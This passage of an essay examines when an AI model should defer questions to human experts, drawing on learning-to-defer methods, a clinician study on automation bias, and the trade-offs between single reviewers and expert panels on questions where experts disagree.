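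Suppose again that a wrong action means a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 1. The model is 80% likely to be right about each of two cases, so a rule of referring any case below 90% would refer both. Acting on the model's answer has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in each case. In the first case, the expert is 98% likely to be right, so a referral has an expected loss of 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 and the model should refer. In the second, the expert is only 70% likely to be right, so a referral has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 and the model should act.

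*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) traces the method to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proved that certain training objectives lead to the best possible routing rule.

Kondadadi and Ortega's own system is a simpler variant that is trained only on the first model's errors and defers to another model instead of a person. It still illustrates how a second opinion can help without being better overall. BioBERT, a classifier for biomedical text, had an F1 score of 0.911 for spotting reports of drug side effects, while GPT-5-nano scored 0.765. Passing 7% of the 500 test sentences to GPT-5-nano raised the combined score to 0.928, because GPT-5-nano caught side effects that BioBERT missed. But a plain confidence cut-off reached 0.921, and Kondadadi and Ortega warn that differences below 0.01 may be noise.

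Applied carelessly, learning to defer could keep unsettled questions with the model when they should go to experts. To count the expert's errors, a developer needs a correct answer for each case, but on an unsettled question this may just be another expert's opinion. If experts divide evenly, both an expert and a model will match that answer half the time. By the same arithmetic, the expected loss is 5 if the model answers and 1 + 5 = 6 if it refers the question, so the rule learns to leave the question with the model. It would mistake honest disagreement among experts for unreliability.

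The developer can avoid this by penalizing the model for answering such questions alone, whichever answer it gives, though that again requires reliable labels.

### How a referral affects the expert

Simulations of referral usually assume that an expert decides a referred case as she would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients could have any combination of these conditions.

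Each clinician first handled three patients without a model and then six with one. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message.

| | No model | Mostly wrong prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
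|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments. But they missed 42% of needed treatments, a statistically significant increase from 31% when they had no model. They also missed more diagnoses (46% compared with 39%), though that difference wasn't significant. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when told that the model had deferred as when they saw a wrong prediction.

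The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. Clinicians who had used similar tools before seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the rest, but the two groups also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to test whether the effect differed between them.

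Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". This slightly overstates the result, because clinicians made more correct decisions when the model deferred than when they saw its incorrect predictions. The experiment also has limits. The cases without a model always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison, and the clinicians were answering an online survey. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a real system would have to estimate this.

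The patients' conditions had accepted diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how experts handle a referral on an unsettled question. It does suggest the wording of the referral matters. An expert who learns only that the model defers has to guess why. A message such as "Two appeal courts disagree about this, and yours hasn't ruled" would explain the problem, and the strongest argument on each side would give her somewhere to start. This detail should reduce misreading, but it could also anchor her on the model's framing, so someone should test it.

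### What an expert adds when experts disagree

The obvious reason to consult an expert is that she is more likely to be right. She can examine the patient, ask questions the user didn't think of, and notice local facts the model lacks. This is a good reason to refer a question that only looks unsettled, because she may find a clear answer.

Accuracy is a weaker reason to send a question to experts when they really are divided on it. If they split evenly on a question that has a right answer, a randomly chosen expert has only an even chance of being right. If the question has no right answer, accuracy is no reason to prefer the expert's answer to the model's.

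I think the better argument for referral is about authority and accountability.

A judge who rules on the toy car settles the matter for the child's parents. She has to give reasons, they can appeal, and later courts can follow her ruling or reject it. A model's answer doesn't settle the matter or come with these checks, even if its reasoning is just as good. Someone must also answer for the decision if it goes badly. Demir notes that courts expect lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source, so a lawyer can't pass the blame to a research tool.

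This argument supports referring a question to someone with the standing to decide it, who isn't always an expert. A law professor may know far more about statutes than the town council, but only the council can amend the park's rule. The woman choosing between a job abroad and caring for her father has no expert to defer to. A counsellor could help her think, but the decision is hers, so the model should return the question to her with the considerations on each side.

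Accountability also requires that reviewers have enough time to think. If seven of every eight referrals are unnecessary, a busy reviewer may start approving the model's suggestions without much thought. She would still be formally responsible, but her review would add little.

A more serious objection is that a single expert's answer can hide disagreement just as well as a model's can. Chandak and colleagues gave medical dilemmas to 25 physicians, and opinion on the typical dilemma was about as divided as an 18–7 vote. Two physicians chosen at random from such a group would disagree about 40% of the time. A patient referred to one of them might hear a firm recommendation, with no sign that another physician would have recommended the opposite.

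Disagreement among human experts tends to become visible over time, because different patients see different doctors and different courts hear similar cases, whereas everyone may consult the same model. But this is little help to a patient who sees only one doctor. A simple remedy is to also ask the expert whether a competent colleague could reasonably decide the question differently.

### One reviewer or a panel

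A panel can reveal disagreement without relying on one person's guess about what her colleagues think. The table shows how often at least one member would dissent if the service drew the panel at random and its members voted independently. The first column of results covers the case where experts in general split 72% to 28%, as the physicians did. The second covers the case where 95% of experts agree and the rest have perhaps made a mistake.

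| Panel size | Experts split 72–28 | Experts split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 80% | 23% |
| 7 | 90% | 30% |

A panel of three would miss the physicians' disagreement 40% of the time. A larger panel would miss it less often but would also produce more stray dissents on nearly settled questions, so a question shouldn't automatically count as unsettled because one expert dissents. The dissenter's reasons help, since they may show that she overlooked a statute or has a serious argument.

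A panel may also be more accurate than a single expert when there is a right answer, but a small panel adds little. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who worked without a model were right 62% of the time. If three clinicians were each that accurate, the majority would be right only about 68% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

The main drawback is the reviewers' time. Sending all 282 referrals from the first example to three reviewers would take 846 readings. If one reviewer instead reads everything first, resolves the settled questions, and passes the 35 unsettled ones to two colleagues, the total falls to 282 + 70 = 352 readings. This works only if she can recognize an unsettled question even when she is sure of her own answer, so the service should check this by occasionally sending the panel a random sample of the questions she resolved.

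How the panel reports its view matters as much as its size. For their answer key, Jabbour and colleagues had at least four physicians independently rate each patient from 1 (the condition is likely) to 4 (unlikely). They averaged the ratings and used a cutoff around the middle of the scale to separate "present" from "absent". Ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 4 average 2.25, so the condition would count as present even though two of the four physicians thought it unlikely. A single verdict is necessary for an answer key, but a user with an unsettled question needs to know that the experts were split. An appeal court provides both by issuing a binding judgment and publishing the dissent.

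No published study seems to have compared single reviewers with panels on questions that a model flagged as unsettled. Until one does, a panel looks most worthwhile when the decision is hard to reverse or will guide many later cases. For a low-stakes question, one reviewer who says that her colleagues might disagree is probably enough.
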